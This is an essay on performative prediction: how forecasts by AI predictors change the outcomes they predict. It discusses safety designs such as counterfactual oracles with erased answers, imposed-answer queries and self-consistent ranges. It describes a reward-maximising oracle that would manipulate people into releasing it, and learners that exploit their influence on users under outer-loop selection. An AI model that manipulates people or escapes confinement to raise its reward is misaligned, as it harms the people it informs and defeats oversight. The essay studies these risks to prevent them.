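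Perdomo takes a third view, that steering can be the purpose of a forecast. He proves that a forecaster can pass every calibration check, so that its forecasts match the frequencies of events, and still have the largest possible error. Suppose the probability of an event always equals the forecast, so f(p) = p. A forecaster that always says 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the event then happens half the time, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this case. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have had no error. Perdomo concludes that accuracy checks alone are too modest a goal, and notes that researchers can also score a forecast by how good the resulting outcomes are.

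Scoring predictions by the outcomes they lead to makes sense for a hospital that predicts heart disease to prevent it. Doing the same with a goal-free predictor would give it the stake in outcomes that its design is supposed to exclude. If it preferred forecasts of 0 or 1 to 0.5, its only reason to push outcomes toward those extremes would be its own score.

### Leaving the choice to audited code

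In the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, the scaffold can ask the predictor, "If the system announced 0.9, how likely would the startup be to succeed?", and repeat the question for other numbers. Each question has one correct answer given the data, so the predictor has no choice to make. Its answers are the values of f, which the scaffold uses to look for a number q that satisfies f(q) = q.

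This works only if the predictor treats the hypothetical announcement as an *intervention*, a change imposed from outside. Otherwise it might treat an announcement of 0.9 as evidence that the accounts are excellent. An intervention may change the predictor's predictions about the founder's future but not its estimates of her past.

When several numbers satisfy the condition, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose among them by audited criteria, including calibration on the fixed data, the size of the gap between q and f(q), and the predicted probability of harm. Of these, only the predicted probability of harm could distinguish the startup's three answers, because the gap is zero for all three and calibration on old records doesn't depend on which number the scaffold releases.

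A designer would have to say what counts as harm. If the harm is employees losing their jobs, the scaffold should announce 0.9. If it is small investors losing their savings, the scaffold might announce 0.1, because a forecast of 0.9 would attract many more of them. Either criterion influences what happens to the startup, and Bengio and colleagues accept this because the criterion is written down where others can check it. Their safeguard therefore depends on how well people write and audit the criteria.

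If no self-consistent answer exists, they suggest releasing a number with approximately the smallest gap between the forecast and the real chance that results from it. When Ines relaxes at 50 per cent, that number is 50 per cent, since her real chance is then 30 per cent and every other forecast misses by more. The forecast is known to be 20 points too high when the scaffold releases it, so it would be sensible to tell her that as well.

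### Committing least about the future

In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that if several predictions are consistent with the world, the system could pick the one that commits least about the future. This rule does not refer to any particular outcome. The footnote does not define "commits least", but the plainest reading is the most uncertain prediction, the one closest to 1/2.

For the startup, this reading selects 0.8 and so reverses the pull towards predictable futures. But 0.8 is precarious in practice, because it stops being true if people round it or react slightly differently than the predictor expected. This reading would also fail to choose between 0.1 and 0.9 if those were the only candidates, because they are equally uncertain. And although the rule does not depend on whether the startup succeeds, it still consistently favours uncertain futures.

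### The smallest self-consistent set

For the same problem, Heitzig proposes that the system announce a set of probabilities, built by a procedure that leaves it no choices. He extends the reaction function so that f(C) is the probability of success after the system announces the set C. Announcing the empty set amounts to declining to answer, so f(∅) is the *no-information baseline*, which is 0.4 in his example.

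Requiring the real probability after announcing C to lie somewhere in C does not settle which set to announce. The set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9. These two sets have no member in common, so no smallest set meets the requirement, and somebody would have to choose again. The full range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

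Heitzig therefore uses the fact that a reader may narrow a range down. A founder who reads "0.1 to 0.4" may settle on 0.3 and act on that. He calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The right-hand side is the set of actual probabilities that result when the reader adopts any part of C, or none of it. The equation requires all of these to be in C, so the answer remains true whatever the reader adopts. It also requires C to contain no other probabilities.

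Let F(C) stand for the right-hand side. A larger set has more subsets, so F(C) never loses members when C grows. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees a smallest C with F(C) = C, which is the answer. This set always contains the baseline, and if the forecast has no effect on the event, it contains only the ordinary probability.

The set can be built in steps, starting from the empty set. The empty set's only subset is itself, so the first step yields {0.4}. The reader may ignore that answer or adopt it, and f(0.4) is about 0.31, so the second step yields {0.31, 0.4}. Heitzig assumes that a founder who reads several numbers reacts to the middle of their range, and that a wide range pulls the result back towards 0.4. Under these assumptions, the four subsets of {0.31, 0.4} give 0.23, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.4 in the third step. Repeating the step indefinitely gives a continuous interval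 from 0.10 to about 0.26 and separate points up to 0.40.

A founder could do little with such a scatter, so Heitzig also restricts the answer to intervals, filling the gaps at every step. He proves a simple result under two conditions. The reaction to a single number must be continuous and must never fall as the number rises, and a range must never provoke a reaction outside the reactions to its members. The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that a reader would reach by starting at the baseline and asking again after each reaction. For the startup those steps are

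0.40 → 0.31 → 0.23 → 0.17 → 0.14 → … → 0.10

and the interval is 0.1 to 0.4. (The founder's response to some narrow ranges breaks the condition on ranges, but in this example the interval comes out the same.)

Running the interval to the nearest stable answer instead could exclude the real chance. If the baseline were 0.6, the interval would be 0.6 to 0.9, but a reader who settled on 0.6 would bring the real chance down to 0.54.

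The procedure leaves the system nothing to choose, but its designers still decide whether to allow scattered sets or only intervals, and whether to report the smallest set at all. Heitzig describes an alternative that must include every self-consistent single answer. For the startup it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and he leaves open which version is better. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Under the theorem's conditions, a baseline of 0.79 gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives 0.81 to 0.9, so a small error in estimating the baseline could change a pessimistic answer to an optimistic one. The predictor also has to estimate reactions to announcements that nobody will ever make, which Heitzig lists as an open problem.

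### What the founder loses

A range is less useful than a number to anyone who has to make a decision. An investor who would put in money if the chance of success were above 0.25 can't decide based on "0.1 to 0.4". She also can't tell from the range alone whether it is wide because the data are poor or because her own decision will affect the result, and more research would help only if the data are poor.

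With the smallest interval, the founder also never learns that a forecast of 0.9 would have come true, because the procedure starts from what would happen without an answer and never reaches 0.9. Heitzig defends this omission by arguing that a reader who honestly starts at the baseline would not reach 0.9. But a founder might reasonably want to know that her investors' confidence is the main thing her startup lacks, and a predictor could reveal this by reporting the reaction function.

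Announcing a range doesn't prevent bad effects either. By Heitzig's formula, announcing 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the startup with a chance of success of about 0.22, while saying nothing would have left it at 0.4. The drop doesn't come from a hidden preference, which Heitzig's construction is meant to rule out, but the founder is still worse off for having asked.

Giving a range is less of a drawback when the range goes to the guardrail that checks answers for harm. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail use the upper end of the estimated range of harm to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or refer the case to someone else. An uncertain forecast then leads to caution, and no one has to settle on a single number.

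## Training on cases where the answer has no effect

To choose a forecast for the founder, the scaffold needs predictions of what would happen after announcements nobody has made, or after no announcement. *Counterfactual training* is meant to teach a predictor to make these predictions without rewarding it for its own influence. Developers can hide some answers at random and score only the hidden ones, or ask what would happen if a particular answer were imposed from outside.

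### Erasing some answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, plan for a bad case. Their *oracle* can affect the world only by answering questions, but it maximises a reward, and at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from confinement. Release would bring it the highest possible reward. For a question about a number F, such as a share price in three months, they propose this procedure:

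1. The oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw erases the answer with a small probability ε.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system records o, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. If S is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², the oracle's expected reward is

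−ε × (Var(F | erased) + (E[F | erased] − o)²)

When nobody reads o, it affects neither the mean nor the variance of F. The oracle's best answer is therefore o = E[F | erased], the expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast. If developers instead scored answers that people had read, the mean and variance would both depend on o, and the oracle could also improve its score by making F less variable. Under the erasure scheme, a manipulative answer doesn't increase the oracle's reward, which is already set to 0 by the time anyone reads the answer.

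Such an oracle would give the startup a 0.4 chance of success, which is its chance if the founder hears no forecast. The three self-consistent forecasts don't affect the oracle's reward. But once the founder and her investors read 0.4, the real chance falls to about 0.31.

The oracle in this design is an agent with a reward, but Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that erasure can also be used with a predictor that only estimates the next item in a record. The predictor can make its estimate on the assumption that nobody will read its answer. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the idea in ordinary machine-learning terms. The predictor keeps learning while people use it, and an erasure is the random selection of a case for training. Dai adds that Paul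 Christiano had described the same procedure, for systems that imitate people, as "counterfactual oversight".

### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers do read them, each company earns 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of its forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The forecaster was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input was the company's identity, and it was trained only on erased cases.

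For a company with an undisturbed profit of 100, the rule gives the following results.

| Published forecast | Profit | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | |
| 50 | 100 | 50 too low |
| 100, the counterfactual forecast | 130 | 30 too low |
| 175, the self-consistent forecast | 175 | 0 |

The self-consistent forecast solves p = 70 + 0.6p. The counterfactual forecast correctly predicts profits if nobody reads it, but publishing it raises profits by 30 per cent. Publishing a forecast of 50 would leave profits unchanged, so the counterfactual forecast isn't the one that affects the company least.

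Armstrong and O'Rourke plot two training curves against the number of erased cases. The network's mean squared error falls to zero on erased cases but not on read cases, because the network keeps predicting the profit that would occur if nobody read its answer. That profit averages 12.5. By the rule above, a perfect counterfactual forecaster would have a mean squared error of about 19 on read cases, which is a typical miss of 4.4.

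The experiment shows which quantity a network learns to predict when trained with erasure. It does not test whether erasure prevents manipulation, because nothing in this setup rewards manipulation. Profits have no randomness for a forecaster to reduce, and each company has only one self-consistent forecast. A network trained on read cases would learn to answer 175 for the company in the table.

For some purposes, the 30 per cent error is harmless. Every company's profit rises by the same proportion, so an investor who wants to know which company will earn the most still gets the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer on a list stays the same whether or not the oracle answers. They use the idea for a different design, a low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, but it can only choose from a short list that its designers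 consider safe. On top answer preserving questions, it gives the same answer as an erasure-trained oracle.

### Two worlds in one diagram

In a causal diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, one path of arrows runs from the answer to the state of the world and on to the reward, so the system can have a control incentive over the world. Everitt and colleagues draw erasure as two versions of this diagram. When people read the answer, the reward is always 0, so no arrow leads into it. When the system is scored, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both the ability to influence the world and a reward for doing so.

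In a later paper, Everitt and colleagues combine the two cases in a *twin network*, a single diagram that contains the actual world and a copy in which nobody reads the answer. Both copies depend on the same background facts, such as a company's products and debts. The important arrows are these:

- background → actual world, and background → unread world
- answer → actual world
- answer → reward, and unread world → reward

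The answer has no path to the reward through either world. It still changes the actual world, as the companies' profits show, but the reward no longer depends on that change.

Holtman builds the two worlds into the system itself. His oracle learns how the real world works from its records, but it chooses its answer in a planning model where people always see a blank screen. Because people read every answer in reality, the records contain no blank screens, and the oracle can't learn from them what people do when they see one. Holtman regards Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a kind of exploration, in which a learner takes actions to find out their effects. Instead of erasing answers, he suggests using records of times when people read an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would have.

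*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a similar method for a general predictive model. The developers set up a random number generator and decide that one unlikely number means "ignore the model's output". They ask the model what will happen if that number comes up. If the generator is truly random, even a deceptive system cannot influence the draw. Developers can ask this question without ever drawing the number, but then they have no real outcome to check the answer against.

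### Imposing an answer

The Scientist AI papers train the predictor on the question that the scaffold later asks, which is how likely the event would be if the system announced q. Fornasiere and colleagues would pose only questions of this kind during training, and Bengio and colleagues write the query as

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q̃ is the answer that the scaffold releases, as distinct from the predictor's own estimate Q, and do() marks q as an intervention. Training would go as follows:

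1. The developers run small experiments in which a forecast can affect what it forecasts, and add the results to the fixed dataset.
2. They generate training questions that contain an imposed answer, for example from fragments of causal models, and train the predictor towards the posterior on them.
3. Wherever a released answer appears in a training calculation, they treat it as a constant, so that no training signal passes back through it into the predictor.

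In the causal diagram, the developers cut the arrow from the predictor's answer to the announcement and put q in its place. The world responds to q, and the score depends on how well the predictor estimated that response. Because the estimate doesn't affect q, it can't change the outcome it describes.

The released answer can also be set to "no prediction", which covers the case where nobody reads the answer. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 100, an imposed-answer predictor should return 100 when no forecast is released, 130 when the forecast is 100, and 175 when the forecast is 175. The network trained with erasure learns only the case with no forecast.

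The two designs also make different assumptions about the system. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a system that would manipulate people to get more reward, and arrange the rewards so that manipulation doesn't increase them. Bengio and colleagues hope that training will never produce a preference for manipulating people, and use the imposed answers to keep one possible source of such preferences out of training.

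### When erased cases differ from read ones

Erasure depends on the predictor behaving the same way whether or not people will read its answer. If it could foresee which answers would be erased, it would have a reason to be accurate only on those, because every other answer earns 0. Dai therefore emphasises unpredictable selection, so that the predictor cannot tell training cases from ordinary ones. If developers erased only the answers to unimportant questions, as they may be tempted to, the predictor could foresee erasure from the question and would get no training on the important ones.

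*Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes an ambiguity that remains even if the draw is perfectly random. In an erased case nobody reads the answer, so what actually happens is also what would happen if nobody read it. A predictor that learned to forecast the actual world would therefore do just as well in training as one that learned to forecast the world where its answer goes unread. Their answers would differ only once people started reading them. For the company in the table, the first would predict 175 and the second 100. For the startup, the first would have three accurate answers, and training would not have settled which to give. The predictor might also forecast a world that contains some oracle without treating that oracle as itself, and so leave out its own effect.

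The automated judge is another weak point. The forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* says that in training cases a secure automated system must compute the reward, and no person or system that might be open to manipulation can see the answer. This is plausible when the judge only subtracts one number from another. But a judge that assesses a written plan or explanation has to understand it, and a system that understands text may be open to manipulation by text.

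Some questions also have no useful answer in the erased case. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and gives it only after a favourable forecast, the patient doesn't get it when the draw erases the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the hospital would have to test the treatment in the erased cases too, or the oracle would have nothing to learn from.

Erasing one answer doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. If the draw erases Ines's February forecast, a gloomy forecast she read in January may still have made her easier to predict. A learner that received credit over several months would benefit from this, even though its developers scored it only on an unread answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each question to be a separate episode, with no reward carried over to the next.

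### The price of unread answers

Each erased answer is lost to someone who wanted it. If the draw erases one answer in a hundred, a predictor needs about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training cases. Ines's forecaster gives her one forecast a month, so it would get one training case about every eight years. Its developers would have to pool cases from many households and hope that hers resembles the others.

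One erasure can cover several questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the reward to be the sum of the scores for many answers, so erasing one quarter's answers could provide 26 company forecasts for training. The outcomes would not be independent, since a recession that quarter would affect all the companies. The judge also has to wait for the outcome, which makes questions about the next decade almost useless for training.

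Erasing answers does the most harm when questions are rare and a lot is at stake. Suppose a public health agency asks about an epidemic and an early warning would save 1,000 lives. If the warning had a one per cent chance of being erased, ten lives would be lost on average. The agency would probably exempt the question from erasure, and the predictor's accuracy on epidemics would then depend on what it learned from erased answers about other things. An oracle that maximises Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward would have no reason to be accurate if it could tell that a question was exempt. Holtman's planning model avoids this loss of life because the agency can read every answer, but its forecasts for a blank screen then depend on how well the system has modelled a situation missing from its records.

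### Forecasters that learn from each other

Erasure can fail when there is a second oracle. If the draw erases one oracle's answer and people then ask another, the first learns to predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. It therefore estimates E[F | its own answer erased], when its users wanted E[F | both answers erased]. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure.

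The companies rule shows how far this can go. Suppose two firms run erasure-trained forecasters for the company with an undisturbed profit of 100. Each erases one answer in a hundred, independently of the other, and when only one forecast is published, investors react to it as in the experiment. In almost every case that the first forecaster trains on, investors have read the second one's forecast, and the reverse is also true. If both begin by forecasting 100, they see profits of about 130 in their training cases and raise their forecasts. Their forecasts then lead to profits of about 147, and so on. The process settles where

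p = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (70 + 0.6p)

which gives a forecast of about 173. Neither forecaster can affect the cases that its own training uses, but together they end up almost at the self-consistent forecast of 175. In the startup example, the same process would take two forecasters from 0.4 to nearly 0.1, and the founder's chances would fall with them.

The firms could avoid this by sharing one draw, so that both answers are withheld together and each forecaster learns the profit of 100. Competing firms would have to agree to this, and to stop their customers from consulting anyone else's forecaster in the meantime. *Conditioning Predictive Models* goes further and recommends predicting a world with no powerful AI systems, or one in which people ignore all of them. If most investors come to rely on AI forecasts, that world may have little in common with the founder's. The paper also warns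 that a predictor that plans across several answers could still have a reason to manipulate the world.

### Which world the question describes

Heitzig objects that the unread forecast describes the wrong world, because the founder intends to read the answer when she asks for it. The assumption that she never learns it is therefore false from the start.

Erasure weakens this objection slightly, because until the draw the founder might never see the answer. Once she is reading it, she knows it was not erased. She could try to correct the forecast herself, but that brings back the problem erasure was supposed to avoid. Suppose investors read a profit forecast of 100, work out that it will produce 130, and act as though they had read 130. The company then earns 148. If they correct for that as well, it earns about 159, and further corrections bring the profit closer to 175.

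Some questions still call for a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the answer. Holtman notes that someone who asks about future risks wants a self-defeating prophecy, a forecast that leads people to prevent what it predicts. For example, a road authority deciding whether to act on a stretch of road needs to know how many people will die there next winter if it does nothing. The guardrail also requires this kind of forecast as its baseline for harm.

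Imposed-answer queries give a better answer to the founder's question. The scaffold's query is what would happen if she read a forecast of 0.1. If the scaffold then releases 0.1, she reads that forecast and the query's premise is true. Heitzig takes the same approach and, like Bengio and colleagues, asks what will happen once someone has read the answer. Several values of q may pass the test, so the scaffold still needs a rule for choosing between them.

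### Checking answers about cases that never occur

Forecasts for imposed answers are harder to check than forecasts for erased answers. The draw sometimes erases the answer so that nobody reads it, and the judge can then compare the forecast with the result. But if the scaffold runs queries for 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 and releases only 0.1, nobody will observe what would have happened if it had released 0.8 or 0.9. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately remains an open problem.

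Old forecasts are a poor substitute. Suppose that past forecasters gave strong startups 0.8 and weak ones 0.2, and that 80 per cent of the strong startups and 20 per cent of the weak ones succeeded. These records would look the same whether forecasts had no effect or always made themselves true. To tell the two apart, someone would have to announce a forecast of 0.8, which nobody believes, for some weak startups chosen at random. This would give some people misleading answers, whereas erasure withholds some answers.

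The small experiments that Bengio and colleagues propose would limit the damage, because they can use situations where a wrong forecast does little harm. The predictor then has to apply what it learned to markets and elections. Bengio and colleagues support this step by requiring every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. This requirement seems reasonable for a forecast that people treat like the ones they are used to. It is more doubtful for a predictor that people trust much more than any earlier forecaster, since the records would contain no reactions to a source trusted that much.

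Heitzig suggests training the network on the outcomes of the reports it does release, provided that no training adjustment passes back through the choice of report. The learning rule would then reward only accuracy, but an outer loop could still reward influence. If two networks were both right about their own announcements, the one that led the scaffold to announce 0.1 would show smaller errors than the one that led it to announce 0.8. A developer who kept the better scorer would therefore be choosing the network that made the startup likely to fail. The consequence-invariant rules prevent this by forbidding the use of such outcomes in the current training run, but this also loses the evidence those outcomes provide.

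Checking the released forecasts against outcomes would not reveal errors in the predictor's estimates of what unreleased forecasts would have caused. Suppose the predictor wrongly estimates that announcing 0.9 would give the startup a 0.6 chance of success. The scaffold rejects 0.9 as inconsistent and announces 0.1 instead. Across many such startups, about one in ten succeeds, so the predictor's record looks accurate.

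## Retraining on a world the predictor has changed

Training on frozen data keeps a forecaster from gaining this incentive, but only for that run. Its developers will eventually want newer records, and by then Ines and thousands of others will have spent a year reading its forecasts. The next forecaster will learn from what they did after reading them. Whether it gains an incentive to influence people depends on what else happens between the two runs.

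In *drift*, each model learns from behaviour that the previous one altered, but nobody favours a model because of its effects. In *selection*, an outer loop keeps models that looked accurate because of their effects on people. In *planning*, a model gives certain answers now to shape what a later training run learns.

### Drift

Suppose that 20 per cent of households like Ines's used to keep to a diet until summer. Once they can read a forecast, a higher one encourages them more, and the reaction function is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The first forecaster, trained on the old records, announces 0.2, and 32 per cent of its readers succeed. If the developers train the next version on that year's records alone, it announces 0.32, and 39.2 per cent succeed. Further retraining gives

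0.2 → 0.32 → 0.392 → 0.435 → 0.461 → … → 0.5

Each retraining closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.5, the self-consistent answer.

The drift does not benefit any model. Each version is the best fit to its records, and the developers never compare versions by their effects. The forecasters' scores even get worse, because an accurate forecast of 0.2 has an expected squared error of 0.16, while an accurate forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, the highest possible for an accurate forecast. So drift need not lead towards more predictable outcomes. Its direction depends on the reaction function, and here the drift more than doubles the success rate without anyone having decided that it should.

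Keeping the old records slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If every year adds the same number of records and the developers train on all of them, the second forecast is 0.26 and the third is 0.292. After ten retrainings the forecast is about 0.37, compared with 0.498 if they had trained on only the latest year each time.

*Performative Prediction* gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. The constant γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the training error around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of that error can change as the model or the data changes. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single performatively stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For one probability scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2,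 so the condition requires the slope of the reaction function to stay below 1 in absolute value. In the diet example, the slope is 0.6.

When the condition fails, retraining can make forecasts cycle or move away from a self-consistent value. If Ines relaxes whenever she reads a forecast of 50 per cent or more, successive versions of her forecaster, each trained on the latest records, will alternate between forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3 forever, and each will be wrong by 50 points. For startups like the one with three self-consistent forecasts, the slope at 0.8 is about 1.17, so retraining would move the forecast to 0.1 if it started below 0.8 and to 0.9 if it started above.

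Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. It includes changes in what each person does and in who is still using the system. Snow on the roads would not count for a crash predictor trained in summer, because the predictor did not cause the snow. They cite a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors relaxed the treatment because of that prediction, the prediction would become false, and the harm would show up in the next dataset.

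### How selection brings the incentive back

Now suppose that a forecast above 0.7 gives people an extra lift, so that f(p) = 0.36 + 0.6p in that range. A forecaster that starts at 0.2 still settles at 0.5 under retraining. One that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.84, then 0.864, and eventually settles at 0.9. Each is then accurate about its own readers. A developer who compares the two forecasters finds an average squared error of 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, and keeps the second.

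The expected squared error of a forecast p has two parts:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and it is zero for both models. The second measures how uncertain the outcome is once people have read the forecast, and it accounts for the whole difference between the models. The developer has rewarded one model for having more predictable readers, although neither training run used any information about effects. A forecaster that settled at 0.1 would have scored equally well, even though most of its readers would have given up. The developer could instead compare forecasters only on whether their probabilities match the observed frequencies, but then one that gave every household the average rate would score as well as one that could tell households apart.

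### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues designed small experiments to test which training methods reveal an incentive of this kind. In the first experiment, a learner receives no input and predicts two numbers at every step. Both numbers have mean 0. The second always has variance 1, while the first has variance σ² when a hidden switch is on and 0 when it is off. The switch is off at the next step exactly when the learner's current prediction for the second number is above 0.5.

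The intended solution is to predict 0 for both numbers. Predicting just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the squared error on that number, but removes σ² from the error on the first number one step later. If σ² were 1, the total expected error per step would be 2 for a learner that always predicted 0 and 1.25 for a learner that kept the switch off.

Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the error at the current step. It does not account for any resulting reduction in error at the next step, so every adjustment moves the second prediction back towards 0. Learners trained this way almost never exploited the switch.

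The experiment then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. It runs many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The score was still prediction error, measured on the last step before each comparison. With large populations, the learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5 for the second number. Larger populations made this more likely because they contained more outliers that happened to benefit from the switch, and more frequent comparisons gave the outer loop more chances to copy them.

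In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. The learner's objective includes only its current reward, so a learner that behaves as intended defects. Learners trained by a standard policy-learning method defected when there was no outer loop. When population-based training was added as an outer loop, many cooperated, giving up current reward for later reward even though their own learning rule did not include later reward.

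This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploited a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it starts from a better position. In their worked example, a learner that switches to defecting earns more than the others for one step, and the outer loop copies it. From then on, the learner plays against its own earlier defection and scores lower than the learners that cooperate.

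Two control experiments separated the explanations. An outer loop that added up reward over its steps, without copying learners, produced cooperation only when it covered more than one step. Q-learning with no outer loop sometimes cooperated because its estimates mixed up the effect of the present action with that of the previous one. This required a particular starting point, from which 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating. Learning from data that a learner's own behaviour keeps changing can therefore be enough to produce cooperation, even in a method meant to consider only the present step.

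### Context swapping and the simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs each learner in a separate copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that sacrifices accuracy to improve its environment then leaves the improvement to the next learner, so it gains no advantage over the others when the outer loop compares them. If a forecaster discouraged Ines in January, it would be moved to a different copy in February, and another forecaster would score well for predicting that she had given up.

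In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except when populations were small and comparisons very frequent. With ten learners compared after every step, those in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

The simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later reused was a less artificial setting. Its ten types of user become more interested in whatever they see, and they visit more or less often depending on how much they liked the article at the top of the page. In each trial, 20 recommenders trained in parallel. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer loop, which compared the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps, and 20 without it. Each pair of trials, one with the loop and one without, started from the same random seed.

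The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, there was less change in users with the outer loop than with ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60 per cent, and more when it was above, so only fairly competent recommenders seem to have exploited the shift.

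The simulation's rules make users change under any training method, and the outer loop only increased that change. This increase occurred only when the simulation started with a roughly even mix of users and when loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping failed here, as it did when Farquhar and colleagues tried it. It did not noticeably reduce the changes in users when the outer loop was present, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting, because the user populations become different and a recommender that fits one population may do badly with another.

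A developer choosing which forecaster to release exerts much weaker pressure than this. She might compare five candidates a year, and in the two tests learners exploited the shift reliably only when populations were large. But she selects as the outer loop does, keeping one set of trained parameters and discarding the others. Krueger and colleagues point out that an outer loop that copies parameters has more control than one that only tunes settings. If developers train each new model from last year's winner, small advantages can accumulate. If they start again from random weights, most of what carries over is the data and the design.

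### Does AI output come back in human data?

All these cases assume that a system's answers change people and that those changes reach the next training set. Plenty of evidence supports the first assumption. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which AI shifted people's opinions while helping them write, search or discuss a topic. They set out to study the whole loop, in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people and then learn them again.

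Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own noisy measurements and also reads the AI's estimate, which the AI has built from the users' stated beliefs. She treats it as independent evidence, although part of it came from her. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's, then a round trip through the loop multiplies recycled confidence by

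(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

When this product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then becomes certain of whatever the early measurements suggested and never settles on the truth. At or below 1, it reaches the truth. With 100 users, the threshold lies at weights of 0.1 on each side, so a group could cross it even if its members heavily discount the AI. They add that people probably trust any one source less as the group behind it grows, so a large user base does not guarantee lock-in.

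They also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. One hundred agents held opinions taken from an internet debating forum, consulted an "authority" that could see everybody's opinions, and then revised their own. On all four topics, opinions that were spread out at first ended up clustered near one extreme. The agents could not get new evidence, and the researchers told them to consult the authority and update, so the result is better evidence of how the loop could work than of how people behave.

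Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year with a site offering OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on moral, political and religious ones. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version, though other measures agreed less well about the last date. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, new model versions were associated with less variety in all six versions of the analysis, but the association was statistically significant in only two.

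Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A bend at the date of a new version suggests that the version changed what people wrote, but it does not show that people's earlier messages had changed the version. A new model trained on no user messages could produce the same bend. OpenAI may not have trained on conversations from this site, and the study assumes that they resemble the ones OpenAI did use. In general, altered behaviour very likely does return to training data, because developers keep collecting text and ratings from a world where many people use AI, but nobody has yet measured how much difference this makes.

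### What the safety argument covers between runs

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal allows developers to record the consequences of a predictor's answers and add them, as ordinary observations, to the dataset for a later training run. This is consistent with their formal model, which assumes that a predictor's answers did not influence its own training records. The assumption still holds for the second predictor because it has not yet answered anybody. The first predictor's answers are part of the past, and the second can treat them as one cause among others of what people did. The enlarged dataset can therefore contain drift without misleading the second predictor about where the drift came from.

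Consequence-invariant training, as informally defined, requires that deployment outcomes not influence the selection of future predictors. However, the formal requirement and the theorem that bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor apply only within one training process. A lab could follow every formal rule in two separate runs and then keep the forecaster whose readers had turned out easier to predict.

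Selection can pick a dangerous predictor only if training has produced one. If each run had at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, choosing among twenty predictors by their results could raise the chance of picking one to at most twenty in a million. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is therefore still useful when developers compare a modest number of models. It offers little reassurance about mild influence, which need not be rare. The forecasters that settled at 0.5 and 0.9 are both accurate, and the paper's definition would count either as dangerous only if its designers had named the change it caused as a harm.

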